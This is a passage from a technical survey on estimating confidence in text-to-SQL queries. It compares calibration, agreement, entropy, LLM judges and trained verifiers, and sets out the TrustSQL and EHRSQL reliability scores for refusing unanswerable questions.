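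The Brier scores were measured after isotonic regression. Rescaling also cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the product of Llama 70B's probabilities on Spider from 0.68 to between 0.11 and 0.12.

The table only partly supports the paper's subtitle, "No Need to Ask—Just Rescale Model Probabilities". Rescaling clearly beat asking with the 8B model, whose self-check was no better than chance on Spider. With the 70B model, asking was slightly better on Spider and clearly better on BIRD. The GPT-4 rows are hard to interpret because the paper gives the identifier of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for that model. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so the 70B result probably better reflects how the two approaches compare today.

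The paper also favours the product over other ways of combining token probabilities, but the evidence conflicts. The product had a higher AUROC than the arithmetic mean on both benchmarks with all four scorers. Entezari Maleki and colleagues found the same on Spider, but on BIRD the mean did better with all four of their models. They attribute this to BIRD's longer queries, in which a few uncertain tokens lower the product. The two papers used different models and prompts, and nobody has explained why their results differ. A company with labelled queries can test both methods.

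Entezari Maleki and colleagues improved on both by choosing which tokens to count. Their method ignores tokens that can't affect the result, such as extra spaces and optional keywords. It also adds together the probabilities of equivalent spellings, such as `!=` and `<>`, so that less probability is split among correct queries. With GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, the mean over the remaining tokens had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.75 and 0.19 for the mean over all tokens.

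### Adding evidence from each clause

These three corrections normally keep the queries in the same order, so they don't improve a poor ranking. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) found that standard corrections cut the ECE of Llama-3.3-70B on questions about tables from 0.315 to below 0.05, but its AUROC stayed at 0.518, barely above chance. Adding facts such as table size and question complexity to Platt scaling raised the AUROC to 0.619.

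Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, take the extra information from the structure of SQL. Agreement between repeated samples usually means that whole queries or their results match. They measure it separately for each clause:

1. The model writes 20 queries for the question. Ten come from random sampling and ten from beam search, a procedure that looks for the most probable queries.
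2. The query with the highest product becomes the system's answer.
3. A parser splits each query into nine parts: SELECT, DISTINCT, FROM, ON, WHERE, GROUP BY, HAVING, ORDER BY and LIMIT.
4. For each part of the answer, the system computes the share of sampled queries that have the same content there. If the answer has no GROUP BY, for example, a sample matches if it has none either. This share is the sub-clause frequency.
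5. A logistic regression, fitted on labelled queries, combines the frequencies into one confidence.

The last step is multivariate Platt scaling, which is Platt scaling with more inputs:

confidence = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ)

SQL can combine two SELECT statements with an operator such as UNION, so the full method uses nine frequencies for each statement and one for the operator. The product of these 19 frequencies is another input. The method computes these 20 inputs separately for random sampling and beam search, which gives 40, and adds the log-probability of the whole query as the 41st.

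In one case from Spider, the model T5 3B selected a shipment number when the question called for an invoice number. Only 15% of the samples had the same SELECT clause, which strongly suggested that the mistake was in that clause.

The earlier mistake of counting orders instead of customers shows how the parts combine. A user asks how many customers ordered something in 2023, and the model writes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`. The frequencies and weights below are invented, and the example leaves out the other inputs.

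| Part of the query | Samples that match | Frequency | Weight | Frequency × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT COUNT(\*) | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| FROM Orders | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| WHERE year = 2023 | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| No GROUP BY | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The last column adds up to 4.5. Adding w₀ = −6 gives −1.5, and the sigmoid of −1.5 is a confidence of 0.18. Most samples counted distinct customers, so the low confidence is justified.

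Now suppose 17 of the 20 samples had agreed on SELECT but only 6 on WHERE, because the year appeared as a range of dates in many of them. This difference is harmless, since both conditions select the same orders. The confidence would be 0.54. In both examples, at most 6 of the 20 queries match the whole answer, so the share of matching queries could not separate the two. The regression can separate them if, in the labelled queries, disagreement about SELECT is a stronger sign of error than disagreement about WHERE.

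Liu and colleagues fitted their corrections on 1,034 Spider questions and 1,000 BIRD questions, then tested them on another 2,148 from Spider and 1,534 from BIRD. Their baseline applied Platt scaling to only the product of the token probabilities.

| Model and benchmark | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | ECE, clauses | AUROC, raw and Platt | AUROC, clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B, Spider | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.720 | 0.779 |
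| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 0.416 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.712 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD | 0.234 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.665 | 0.717 |

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from plain Platt scaling, which needs no extra samples. The clauses add a smaller improvement and also rank queries better, which helps the system detect errors. For Llama 70B on BIRD, the raw product has a Brier score of 0.287 (lower is better), worse than the 0.249 that would come from giving every query the model's overall accuracy as its confidence. Platt scaling lowers the score to 0.232, and the clauses lower it to 0.214.

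The clauses also make the confidence scores more varied. After plain Platt scaling, 67% of T5's queries on Spider had a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and most of Llama 8B's queries on BIRD had a confidence near 0.3. Multivariate scaling spread the scores out, and its largest changes were usually in the right direction. For the 1% of T5 queries whose confidence it raised most, the average went from 0.46 to 0.83, and 71% of those queries were correct.

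A method with a low average calibration error can still be poorly calibrated on hard questions. BIRD labels 9% of its test questions "challenging", and Llama 8B got only 17% of those right. The clause method's ECE on these questions was 0.147, more than three times its overall ECE. The people most likely to ask such questions would therefore get the least reliable confidence numbers.

### What a company needs

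The first obstacle is getting token probabilities. Liu and colleagues used open models because closed models such as GPT-4o did not give them the probabilities and control over sampling they needed. Part of this information is available from some closed models, but according to *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Anthropic does not provide token probabilities. Ramachandran and Sarawagi's design suggests using an open model to score a query that a closed model generated. The company then has to run a second model and give it the schema.

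The clause method also needs more computing power. The 8B model took about 4.5 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor to generate the 20 queries for each Spider question, judging by the total hours Liu and colleagues give. The 70B model needed more than three minutes of processor time per BIRD question, spread over eight processors, although Liu and colleagues note that fewer would have worked.

Labelling queries takes more work, because somebody who knows the data has to decide whether each past query was right, and wrong labels make the correction wrong too. Plain Platt scaling has only two weights to fit, so a few hundred labels may be enough. For multivariate scaling, Liu and colleagues suggest that the number of labels should grow with the square of the number of inputs. Taken literally, that means about 1,700 labels for 41 inputs, which is more than they had. A company with fewer labels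 could use random sampling alone, which leaves 21 inputs.

It's less clear whether the labels must come from the company's own databases. Ramachandran and Sarawagi tested this with the Llama 70B product and a threshold of 0.9:

| Where the labels came from | Correct among accepted queries | Correct queries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, other databases | 90.4% | 41.0% |
| Spider, same database | 86.1% | 57.3% |
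| BIRD, other databases | 72.8% | 2.8% |
| BIRD, same database | 65.1% | 8.7% |

They conclude that labels from the same database work better, because the system then accepts more of the correct queries. But it also accepts more wrong ones, which may matter more to a company that runs accepted queries without review. At a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of accepted queries should be correct, but neither version reaches that on BIRD. The same-database corrections may have had too few labels, since BIRD has only about 140 test questions per database and Spider about 50.

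Averages also hide large differences between databases. When the labels came from other databases, the share of accepted queries that were correct ranged from 73% on one Spider database to 100% on six others. Before trusting a threshold, a company should check it on each of its important databases, even if it can label only a few dozen queries for each.

A company also has to refit the correction when it changes the model. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Spider, T5 and Llama 8B were both about 74% accurate, but their raw scores had very different errors. Llama's ECE was 0.416, an average gap of about 42 points between its scores and its accuracy. Its scores must have been mostly too low, because scores that are too high can exceed an accuracy of 74% by at most 26 points on average. A correction that raises Llama's scores could badly inflate those of a model that is already overconfident.

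Changes to the schema or to the kinds of questions people ask can have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled cases and the new cases come from the same distribution. Somov and Tutubalina tested fine-tuned models on questions that involved new databases or new forms of query, and none of the models was well calibrated. Platt scaling and isotonic regression helped, but the researchers had fitted them on a sample of the new data, which a company that has just added 50 tables doesn't have yet. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that on Spider, models became more overconfident as questions became less familiar, so the confidence numbers may be least reliable just after a change.

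Liu and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because their correction worked on databases it had not seen, though these came from the same benchmark as the labelled ones. Neither paper fits a correction on one benchmark and tests it on another, or on a private warehouse like those in BEAVER. They also don't test models that reason at length before writing a query. Such a model may resolve the uncertainty during its reasoning, and the tokens of the final query would then all have probabilities near 1 and carry little information.

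Both papers use benchmarks in which every question has an answer, so their corrections are fitted without any questions that the system should have refused. Neither method can catch a mistake that the model makes confidently every time, as it might in the count of sites, because the token probabilities and clause frequencies would all be close to 1.

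## Which signals tell a correct query from a wrong one

Since recalibration does little for a poor ranking, both designs depend on a raw signal that separates right queries from wrong ones. Dave and colleagues group the available signals into three families: sampling and consistency, token probabilities, and execution. Splitting them into five makes it easier to compare what each one needs:

| Signal | How the system computes it | What it needs |
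|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Measures how widely the model spread its probability at each token | The model's token probabilities |
| Agreement | Writes several queries for one question and finds the share that match | Several model calls |
| Execution results | Runs the query and looks for errors or an empty result | Access to the database |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model that wrote the query for a number from 0 to 100 | A longer prompt or a second call |
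| LLM judge | Gives a model the question, schema and query, and asks whether the query is correct | A call to the judge |

Methods that use token probabilities are called white-box, and methods that use only the model's output are called black-box.

The entropy of one token is

H = −Σ p × ln p,

summed over every token the model could have written at that point. It adds something to the probability of the chosen token. Suppose the model picks a column name with a probability of 0.40. If one other column has the remaining 0.60, entropy is 0.67. If 60 other tokens have 0.01 each, entropy is 3.13, because the model had no clear alternative. But entropy, like the product of the token probabilities, also penalises a model for hesitating between two equivalent spellings.

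Agreement depends on what counts as a match. Suppose a model writes eight queries for "How many orders were placed in 2023?":

| What the query counts | Condition | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `COUNT(*)` | `year = 2023` | 3 | 1,480 |
| `COUNT(order_id)` | `year = 2023` | 2 | 1,480 |
| `COUNT(*)` | A range of dates | 2 | 1,480 |
| `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` | `year = 2023` | 1 | 912 |

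The largest group of queries with matching text has 3 of the 8, for an agreement of 0.38, while the largest group with matching results has 7, for an agreement of 0.88. Comparing results avoids penalising harmless differences in wording, but results can match by accident. If every customer had ordered exactly once in 2023, the last query would have returned 1,480 too.

### Refusing on the basis of entropy

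Somov and Tutubalina used the highest entropy of any token as the uncertainty of the whole query, reasoning that a query is only as reliable as its least certain token. For GPT-4, where they could not get the full probabilities, they used the average log-probability instead. They then used a selective classifier to decide from this number whether to show the query, and compared three versions of it: a threshold, a logistic regression and a Gaussian mixture. The mixture fits two bell curves to past scores, one for correct queries and one for errors, and assigns each new query to the more likely curve.

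Averaged over five models and four test sets, the mixture caught 80% of the wrong queries but rejected more than half of the correct ones. The share of questions with a correct answer fell from just over 60% to 25%. The other two classifiers caught 87% of the wrong queries and left about 14% of questions with a correct answer. In several tests, the logistic regression rejected every query.

The averages hide large differences between tests. The coverage and selective risk in this table follow from the accuracy and detection rates that Somov and Tutubalina give for the mixture:

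| Model and test | Accuracy before refusals | Wrong queries caught | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, hospital records | 71% | 92% | 65% | 4% |
| T5-3B, new databases | 71% | 82% | 32% | 17% |
| T5-3B, longer queries than in training | 28% | 85% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-4, new databases | 77% | 98% | 19% | 2% |

T5-3B was equally accurate on hospital records and on new databases, but refusal worked far better on the hospital records, where the model had trained on the same database. On longer queries, the classifier caught 85% of the errors, but the model made so many that about half of the answers the classifier let through were still wrong.

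The hospital test also includes unanswerable questions, which partly explains the good result. The classifier caught queries written for these questions more often than wrong queries written for answerable ones. The models tended to be more certain when they misread an answerable question than when they tried to answer an unanswerable one. Entropy is therefore better suited to refusing unanswerable questions than to catching silent errors. Somov and Tutubalina had expected uncertainty to rise with the length of a wrong query and the number of tables and columns in it, but they found no clear relationship.

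### White-box against black-box methods

Entezari Maleki and colleagues compared both kinds of method on the development sets of Spider and BIRD. These are their results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | AUROC, Spider | AUROC, BIRD | ECE, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, mean | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Schema tokens only, mean | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| SQL-aware tokens, mean | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| SQL-aware tokens, product | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
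| Agreement of results | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Agreement of tables, columns and values | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Stated confidence, after seeing the result | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The SQL-aware methods skip unimportant tokens and merge equivalent spellings. In one example from BIRD, the model correctly counted comments with a score above 60, but its first token, SELECT, had a probability of only 0.20. The mean over all tokens was 0.79, while the SQL-aware score was above 0.99. Skipping unimportant tokens helped most. AUROC for GPT-3.5 on BIRD fell by 5.7% without that step, 3.8% without merging upper and lower case, and about 1% or less without any one of the other steps.

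The model's stated confidence was the weakest signal. On BIRD, it was off by 52 percentage points on average and was only slightly better than chance at ranking correct queries above wrong ones. When the model reasoned step by step with up to 1,000 rows of the query's result, the average error fell to 30 points, but the ranking barely improved.

On these figures white-box methods beat agreement, but on BIRD their lead depends on running the queries. Entezari Maleki and colleagues also give results without this execution feedback for two older models:

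| BIRD | AUROC without execution | AUROC with execution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SQL-aware mean | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, agreement of results | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL-aware mean | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, agreement of results | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Without execution feedback, the white-box method scores about the same as agreement for GPT-3.5 and slightly lower for DeepSeek. Execution feedback barely improves agreement because agreement already uses the execution results. On Spider, the feedback added less than 0.01 to any of these scores.

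The gain on BIRD probably comes from queries that fail to run, since the label on the figures without execution indicates that they include such queries. If so, the gain helps users less than it appears to, because they would notice those errors anyway.

### Why agreement reaches a limit

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, by Robert Richardson, compares these signals most directly. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions about eight databases. The prompt included the schema and BIRD's written hints. The system answered with the most frequent query, which was correct for 45.1% of the questions.

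| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Similarity between the question and the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
| Agreement of results | 0.613 |
| Agreement of query structure | 0.619 |
| Average log-probability | 0.669 |
| Agreement of query text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

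Checking whether a query ran and returned rows did not help distinguish correct queries from wrong ones. The three kinds of agreement scored between 0.61 and 0.68, and token probabilities did no better.

Agreement between sampled queries can miss errors because a model can repeat its mistakes. This happened most on simple questions, where agreement of query text had an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.755 for the GPT-4o judge. On questions that needed arithmetic, nesting, conditional logic or grouping, the samples varied more when the model was wrong, so agreement had a higher AUROC of 0.690, compared with 0.763 for the judge.

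Richardson found that agreement between queries' text was a better signal of correctness than agreement between their results. Entezari Maleki and colleagues found that agreement between results was the best of the three kinds they tried, but they did not test exact text. Text may have done better in Richardson's test because a simple question can be written in SQL in fewer ways, so matching text is partly a sign that the question is easy.

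More elaborate measures of agreement are no better at telling correct queries from wrong ones. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 samples per question from XiYanSQL, a model specialised in SQL, and grouped them by result. The share in the largest group, the number of groups and two other measures all had an AUROC of about 0.67, while average log-probability reached 0.70. Agreement looked better when two queries had to return the same result on dozens of test databases instead of one, but for this model, most of that advantage disappeared when SQL experts judged the answers.

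Eight samples also give only a rough estimate. If a model produces its most common result 75% of the time, the share among eight samples will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 100 times on each of 127 questions, including 44 from two companies. They measured how consistently the model got each question right or wrong, so a question it got wrong every time counted as 100% consistent. They treated the figure as settled once it stayed within 5 points for the next 30 runs. Only 21% of the questions settled within the first ten runs.

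Disagreement can still help a system decide what to do about a doubtful query. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) separates variation that comes from different readings of the question from variation in how the model answers a given reading. The first calls for a clarifying question and the second for human review. A system could not choose between these responses using a single agreement score. The quarter of queries that scored high on both kinds of variation contained 51% of the errors, so a query in that group was about three times as likely to be wrong as one outside it.

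### Asking a judge

Richardson's judges received the schema, the question, BIRD's hint and the query, but not the query's result. The OpenAI judges had to answer YES or NO, and the score was the probability of YES as the first token. Claude instead gave a score from 0 to 100.

The hints mattered more than the schema. One judge, apparently GPT-4o-mini, had an AUROC of 0.692 when it received only the question and the query, 0.688 with the schema added, and 0.724 with the hint added. A company that uses a judge should therefore give it written business rules and the meanings of coded values. In the count of sites, a note that the location column is no longer in use could let a judge reject the query.

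Adding agreement to the GPT-4o judge slightly lowered the AUROC, to 0.754, while adding Claude, a judge from another provider, raised it to 0.822. The scores from GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of only 0.43, so the judges often made different mistakes. Richardson combined the scores with a logistic regression, fitted on one part of the data and tested on another. The combined ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o alone and 0.21 for Claude alone.

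To test refusals, Richardson set a target for selective risk, chose a threshold on half of the questions and measured the outcome on the other half. The reliability scores, RS, in the last two columns follow from his figures:

| Target risk | Coverage | Selective risk | RS(1) | RS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9% | 14% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 27% | 24% | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| 0.40 | 58% | 38% | 0.14 | −0.52 |

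Agreement could not meet any of the three targets. At a target of 0.30, the ensemble answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. The ensemble is still of limited use, because it withheld more than half of the correct queries at that target, and at a penalty of 4, refusing every question would have scored higher.

Having the model check its own work was less effective than using a judge. GPT-4o-mini reviewed each of its queries, revised it if necessary and stated a confidence, but accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%. Nearly all the stated confidences were 0.9 or higher, so a user who relied on them would have trusted nearly every query, even though more than half were wrong. The confidences averaged 0.97, which gave an ECE of 0.50, and their AUROC of 0.637 was lower than that of agreement.

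A weak judge can also do harm. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examines a GPT-4o-mini judge that a company was already using. On 200 randomly chosen queries, the judge's agreement with the researchers' own verdicts was 0.42 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two newer models, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.94 and 0.93. The queries all concerned a single table of synthetic customer data, so the newer judges might do worse on a large data warehouse.

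On a second set, mostly queries the old judge had flagged, it rejected 77% of the correct ones. The judge's prompt included the first ten rows of each result, and about two-thirds of the false alarms occurred when those rows contained the income codes E and z. The judge rejected these queries for including invalid grades, although the codes were legitimate and the questions didn't require excluding them. Removing the rows from the prompt stopped most of these false alarms, but the judge then missed 60% of the wrong queries. Execution results can therefore mislead a judge that lacks information about what the values mean.

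Liu, Wu and Fang also found that adding a second judge helps only if it is accurate enough. When GPT-5.4-mini and the old judge disagreed, GPT-5.4-mini was right in 142 of 154 cases, and combining their verdicts lowered kappa. Combining three stronger judges worked better. A majority vote gave a kappa of 0.73 on all queries. When the system accepted only unanimous verdicts, kappa was 0.79 on the 90% of queries where the judges agreed, and the other 10% went to a person.

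### Training a verifier on known databases

A company can also train a smaller model to do the judge's job. Richardson trained verifiers on 6,400 labelled examples, eight queries for each of the 800 questions. Labelling them took no extra human work, because a program could run each query and compare its result with the reference query's result in BIRD. He tested the verifiers on databases they had seen in training and on held-out databases.

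| Verifier | AUROC, known databases | AUROC, new databases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on agreement, log-probability and text features | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o as judge, without training | | 0.710 |

The trained verifiers were about as good as a single large judge on known databases, but no better than agreement on new ones. Richardson interprets this to mean that they had learned patterns particular to each schema, such as which columns tend to appear in wrong queries, rather than how to check a query against a question.

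The trained verifiers' drop on new databases may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The figures for new databases are averages of a separate AUROC for each database, while the figures for known databases may pool all the questions. If so, part of the drop comes from the averaging. GPT-4o, which was not trained as a verifier, also scores lower when averaged this way, at 0.710 instead of 0.770. But it still did better than the trained verifiers on every held-out database.

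Several attempts to close the gap failed. Training on 28 databases instead of 8 raised AUROC on new databases only to 0.682. Using a 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 1.5-billion-parameter one made almost no difference. Training the small model to imitate a strong judge's reasoning lowered AUROC to 0.564. Richardson did not test a much larger model or a much broader training set, and either might still work.

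For a company with a fixed schema, a trained verifier is a good option. At a target risk of 20%, the simple classifier answered 21% of the questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 1% for agreement. It doesn't call a large judge, but it uses agreement as an input, so the system must still write several queries per question. The main drawback is that somebody who knows the data would have to write a correct reference query for each question, and Richardson's set averaged 100 questions per database.

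The same verifier could also improve the answers. *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026) trained verifiers on execution labels and used them to choose among several candidate queries. On BIRD and Spider, this improved accuracy moderately but consistently over choosing the most common result, and by more on difficult questions.

A company that often adds databases, or sells its product to customers with different schemas, should use a large judge model for any database without labelled queries. It could switch to a trained verifier once it has enough labels. Even a company with a single warehouse should retest its verifier after a major schema change, because new tables may differ from the verifier's training data as much as a new database would.

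### Old generators, newer judges

The queries in these comparisons came from models that are now old. GPT-4o-mini was right on 45% of Richardson's questions, while the best current models score in the mid-80s on BIRD. With a better generator, a system could answer far more questions at the same selective risk, even if its confidence signal ranked queries no better.

Judges may not keep their lead over agreement. When Richardson replaced the generator with GPT-4.1-mini, which was right on 52% of the questions, the AUROC of the GPT-4o-mini judge fell from 0.724 to 0.677, and that of agreement fell from 0.675 to 0.641. He attributes the judge's decline to subtler errors and recommends a judge at least as strong as the generator. A company that uses the strongest model to write its queries can't find a stronger judge, but it can use a comparable model from another provider. Liu, Wu and Fang's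 results suggest that current judges are much better than the ones Richardson tested, although the queries in their study were also easier to check. Venkat and Anjali test both agreement and judges on a newer model in their audit of a commercial system.

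## Penalising wrong answers: TrustSQL and a clinical database agent

TrustSQL, the 2024 benchmark that introduced the reliability score, tests whether a whole system writes a correct query when one exists and refuses when none does. The questions come from four older datasets: ATIS on flights, Advising on university courses, EHRSQL on hospital records, and Spider on many small databases. ATIS, Advising and EHRSQL have one database each, so a model can train on the same tables it is tested on. Spider's test questions are about databases that are new to the model.

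Half of the questions in each test set are unanswerable. TrustSQL calls these infeasible and divides them into five kinds. The invented examples below use the Orders table, which holds only order and customer numbers, dates and amounts. The last column gives the share of each kind that GPT-4o refused when given the question and schema but no query, as a range across the four datasets.

| What the question needs | Example | GPT-4o refused |
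|---|---|---|
| A column whose name resembles a real one | "What was the total tax amount in 2023?" | 78–96% |
| A column that such a table might well have | "Which orders arrived late?" | 73–99% |
| A column that has nothing to do with the table | "What is customer 12's blood type?" | 98–100% |
| A task that SQL cannot do | "Predict next year's orders." | 91–99% |
| Knowledge from outside the database | "What is the legal deadline for a refund?" | 99–100% |

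Questions that nearly match the schema are the hardest to refuse. In one case from Spider, a user asked for the average attendance capacity of all shows. The database had a column for attendance but none for capacity. The system averaged the attendance column and returned 1,326.4, and GPT-4o missed the error both when it checked the question and when it checked the query.

### Why refusing everything was hard to beat

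TrustSQL compares two designs. In a pipeline, one model checks whether the question is answerable, another writes the query, and a third step checks the query. In the best pipeline, GPT-3.5 wrote the queries and GPT-4o did both checks. A unified method uses a single model and refuses when that model seems unsure. In one such method, GPT-3.5 wrote five queries and the system answered only if all five agreed. In another, the system refused if the uncertainty of the least certain token from T5-3B, a small model trained on each dataset, exceeded a threshold.

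These models are several generations old, so the scores are now history. TrustSQL multiplies the reliability score by 100, and a system that refuses everything scores 50. At a penalty of 10, the best results were barely better than that or worse:

| Test set | Answerable questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions answered | Best RS(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 476 | 43 | 3 | 0 | 51.4 |
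| Advising | 533 | 97 | 12 | 2 | 45.8 |
| EHRSQL | 934 | 150 | 8 | 12 | 46.7 |
| Spider | 527 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |

The top-scoring system on Spider was a version of T5 that refused questions too unlike its training data. Its threshold was so strict that it answered only one question in the entire test.

The GPT pipeline had the best score on the other three sets. On ATIS, GPT-3.5 alone wrote 388 right queries and 88 wrong ones for the answerable questions. The two checks removed 85 of the wrong queries but also 345 of the right ones. The score still rose, because each wrong answer lost as many points as ten right answers earned. With both checks, the pipeline answered about one in ten of the answerable questions.

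On EHRSQL, the pipeline lost more points by answering unanswerable questions than by writing wrong queries for answerable ones. A wrong query for an answerable question scores 10 points less than a refusal. Answering an unanswerable question scores 11 less, because refusing it would have earned a point. The pipeline lost 132 points on the 12 unanswerable questions it answered and 80 on its 8 wrong queries. If it had refused those 12 unanswerable questions, it would have scored 53.7, more than a system that refuses every question.

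The ranking also depends heavily on the share of unanswerable questions. The last column below recalculates the EHRSQL scores for a workload in which only a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, assuming that each method behaves as it did in the test:

| Method on EHRSQL | Right | Wrong | Unanswerable questions answered | RS(10), half unanswerable | RS(10), a tenth unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
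| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 10 |
| Pipeline with both checks | 150 | 8 | 12 | 46.7 | 15 |
| Five GPT-3.5 queries that all agree | 463 | 27 | 26 | 45.0 | 26 |
| T5-3B with a threshold | 725 | 26 | 65 | 36.6 | 47 |

The order reverses completely. T5 answered 80% of the answerable questions and got 97% of those answers right. Most hospitals would prefer that to a system that answers 17%. T5 came last of the four in TrustSQL because it also answered 65 of the 934 unanswerable questions. A company should therefore estimate how many of its own users' questions are unanswerable before choosing a method by its TrustSQL score.

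However, T5 was much less accurate on EHRSQL questions whose query structure it had not seen in training. It wrote correct queries for at least 99% of questions with structures it had seen, but for only 23% of easy questions and 55% of hard questions with new structures.

TrustSQL also chose T5's confidence threshold using a penalty of 1 for wrong queries, then kept it when the penalty was 10. It sorted the queries in a validation set from most to least confident, added 1 for each right query and subtracted 1 for each wrong one, and set the threshold where the running total stopped rising. At a penalty of 10, Chow's rule requires a confidence of at least 0.91. A stricter threshold might have helped T5 considerably.

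### The EHRSQL 2024 shared task

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes a contest that used this score on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised patient data. The test had 1,167 questions, about 20% of them unanswerable, so refusing every question scored 20. The organisers ranked teams by RS(10) and also reported scores with penalties of 0, 5 and N, where N is the number of questions.

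The winning team, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024*, lists the scores. The last column here follows from the gap between RS(0) and RS(10):

| Team | RS(0) | RS(5) | RS(10) | RS(N) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2 | 84.8 | 81.3 | −712 | 8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6 | 78.8 | 74.9 | −817 | 9 |
| ProbGate | 81.9 | 78.1 | 74.2 | −818 | 9 |
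| KU-DMIS | 72.1 | 65.6 | 59.2 | −1,428 | 15 |
| TEAM_optimist | 14.1 | −349.6 | −713.4 | −84,886 | 849 |

At a penalty of N, every wrong answer subtracts 100 points on this scale, so a system must make no mistakes to stay above zero, and no team did. The winner's eight mistakes in 1,167 questions took its score from 88 to −712. Every entry scored lower than a system that refused every question would have. A score with this penalty is useful only where a single error is intolerable.

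At a penalty of 10, the results were far better than in TrustSQL. The winning system gave a wrong answer to less than 1% of all questions and refused about 130 answerable ones, roughly one in seven. It worked in four steps:

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 5,124 questions, only 450 of them unanswerable.
2. It ran this model on the development and test questions, took those the model labelled unanswerable, added them to the training data and fine-tuned the model again.
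3. It refused queries whose least certain token had an entropy above a threshold, which it set according to the share of unanswerable questions it expected.
4. It ran the remaining queries and refused any that produced an error or no result.

The second step gave the system an advantage that a live product wouldn't have, because the model was trained on the same questions it then had to answer. A real service can easily collect its users' questions, as Jo and colleagues argue, but next month's questions will still be new to the model. The third step needs a good estimate of the share of unanswerable questions. The fourth withholds some correct answers, since an empty result is right if, say, no patient received a certain drug.

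The winning system used a threshold on entropy and never computed the probability that a query was correct. The threshold was enough for a contest with a fixed set of questions and one main penalty.

### Newer models still answer unanswerable questions

Models have since become much better at writing the queries. In *M3*, Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025) connected two models to the same MIMIC-IV data and tested them on questions from the contest. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 94 of 100 answerable questions, and gpt-oss-20B, an open model that can run on a laptop, was right on 93. Neither had any training for the task. But gpt-oss-20B refused only 69 of 100 unanswerable questions. The researchers did not test Claude on unanswerable questions.

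With those results, gpt-oss-20B would have an RS(10) of about −30 on a test with the contest's mix of questions, if all its failures counted as wrong answers. Refusing every question would score 20. Slightly more than half of the lost points would come from the unanswerable questions, which make up only a fifth of the test.

In 12 of its 31 failures, gpt-oss-20B ran a valid query on the wrong data and gave the result a misleading name. When asked for the invoice numbers of female patients who were still alive, it returned values from a column of event identifiers and labelled them invoice numbers. The label makes the error harder to notice. In another 15 failures, it answered from general knowledge, for example by summarising a drug's side effects. A product that can only display query results would avoid most of those 15.

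Frontier models have a similar weakness with spreadsheets. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made questions about spreadsheets and CSV files unanswerable by deleting necessary data or adding contradictory values. A model earned a full point for refusing or asking for clarification with the right reason, and half a point for noticing the problem but answering anyway. The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, earned 24% of the points. The models were especially poor at noticing contradictory values. The benchmark doesn't test text-to-SQL, and its files are deliberately damaged, so the rate in ordinary use may differ. Still, the results suggest that a better model won't necessarily refuse more often when it should.

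### Checking the query in a separate step

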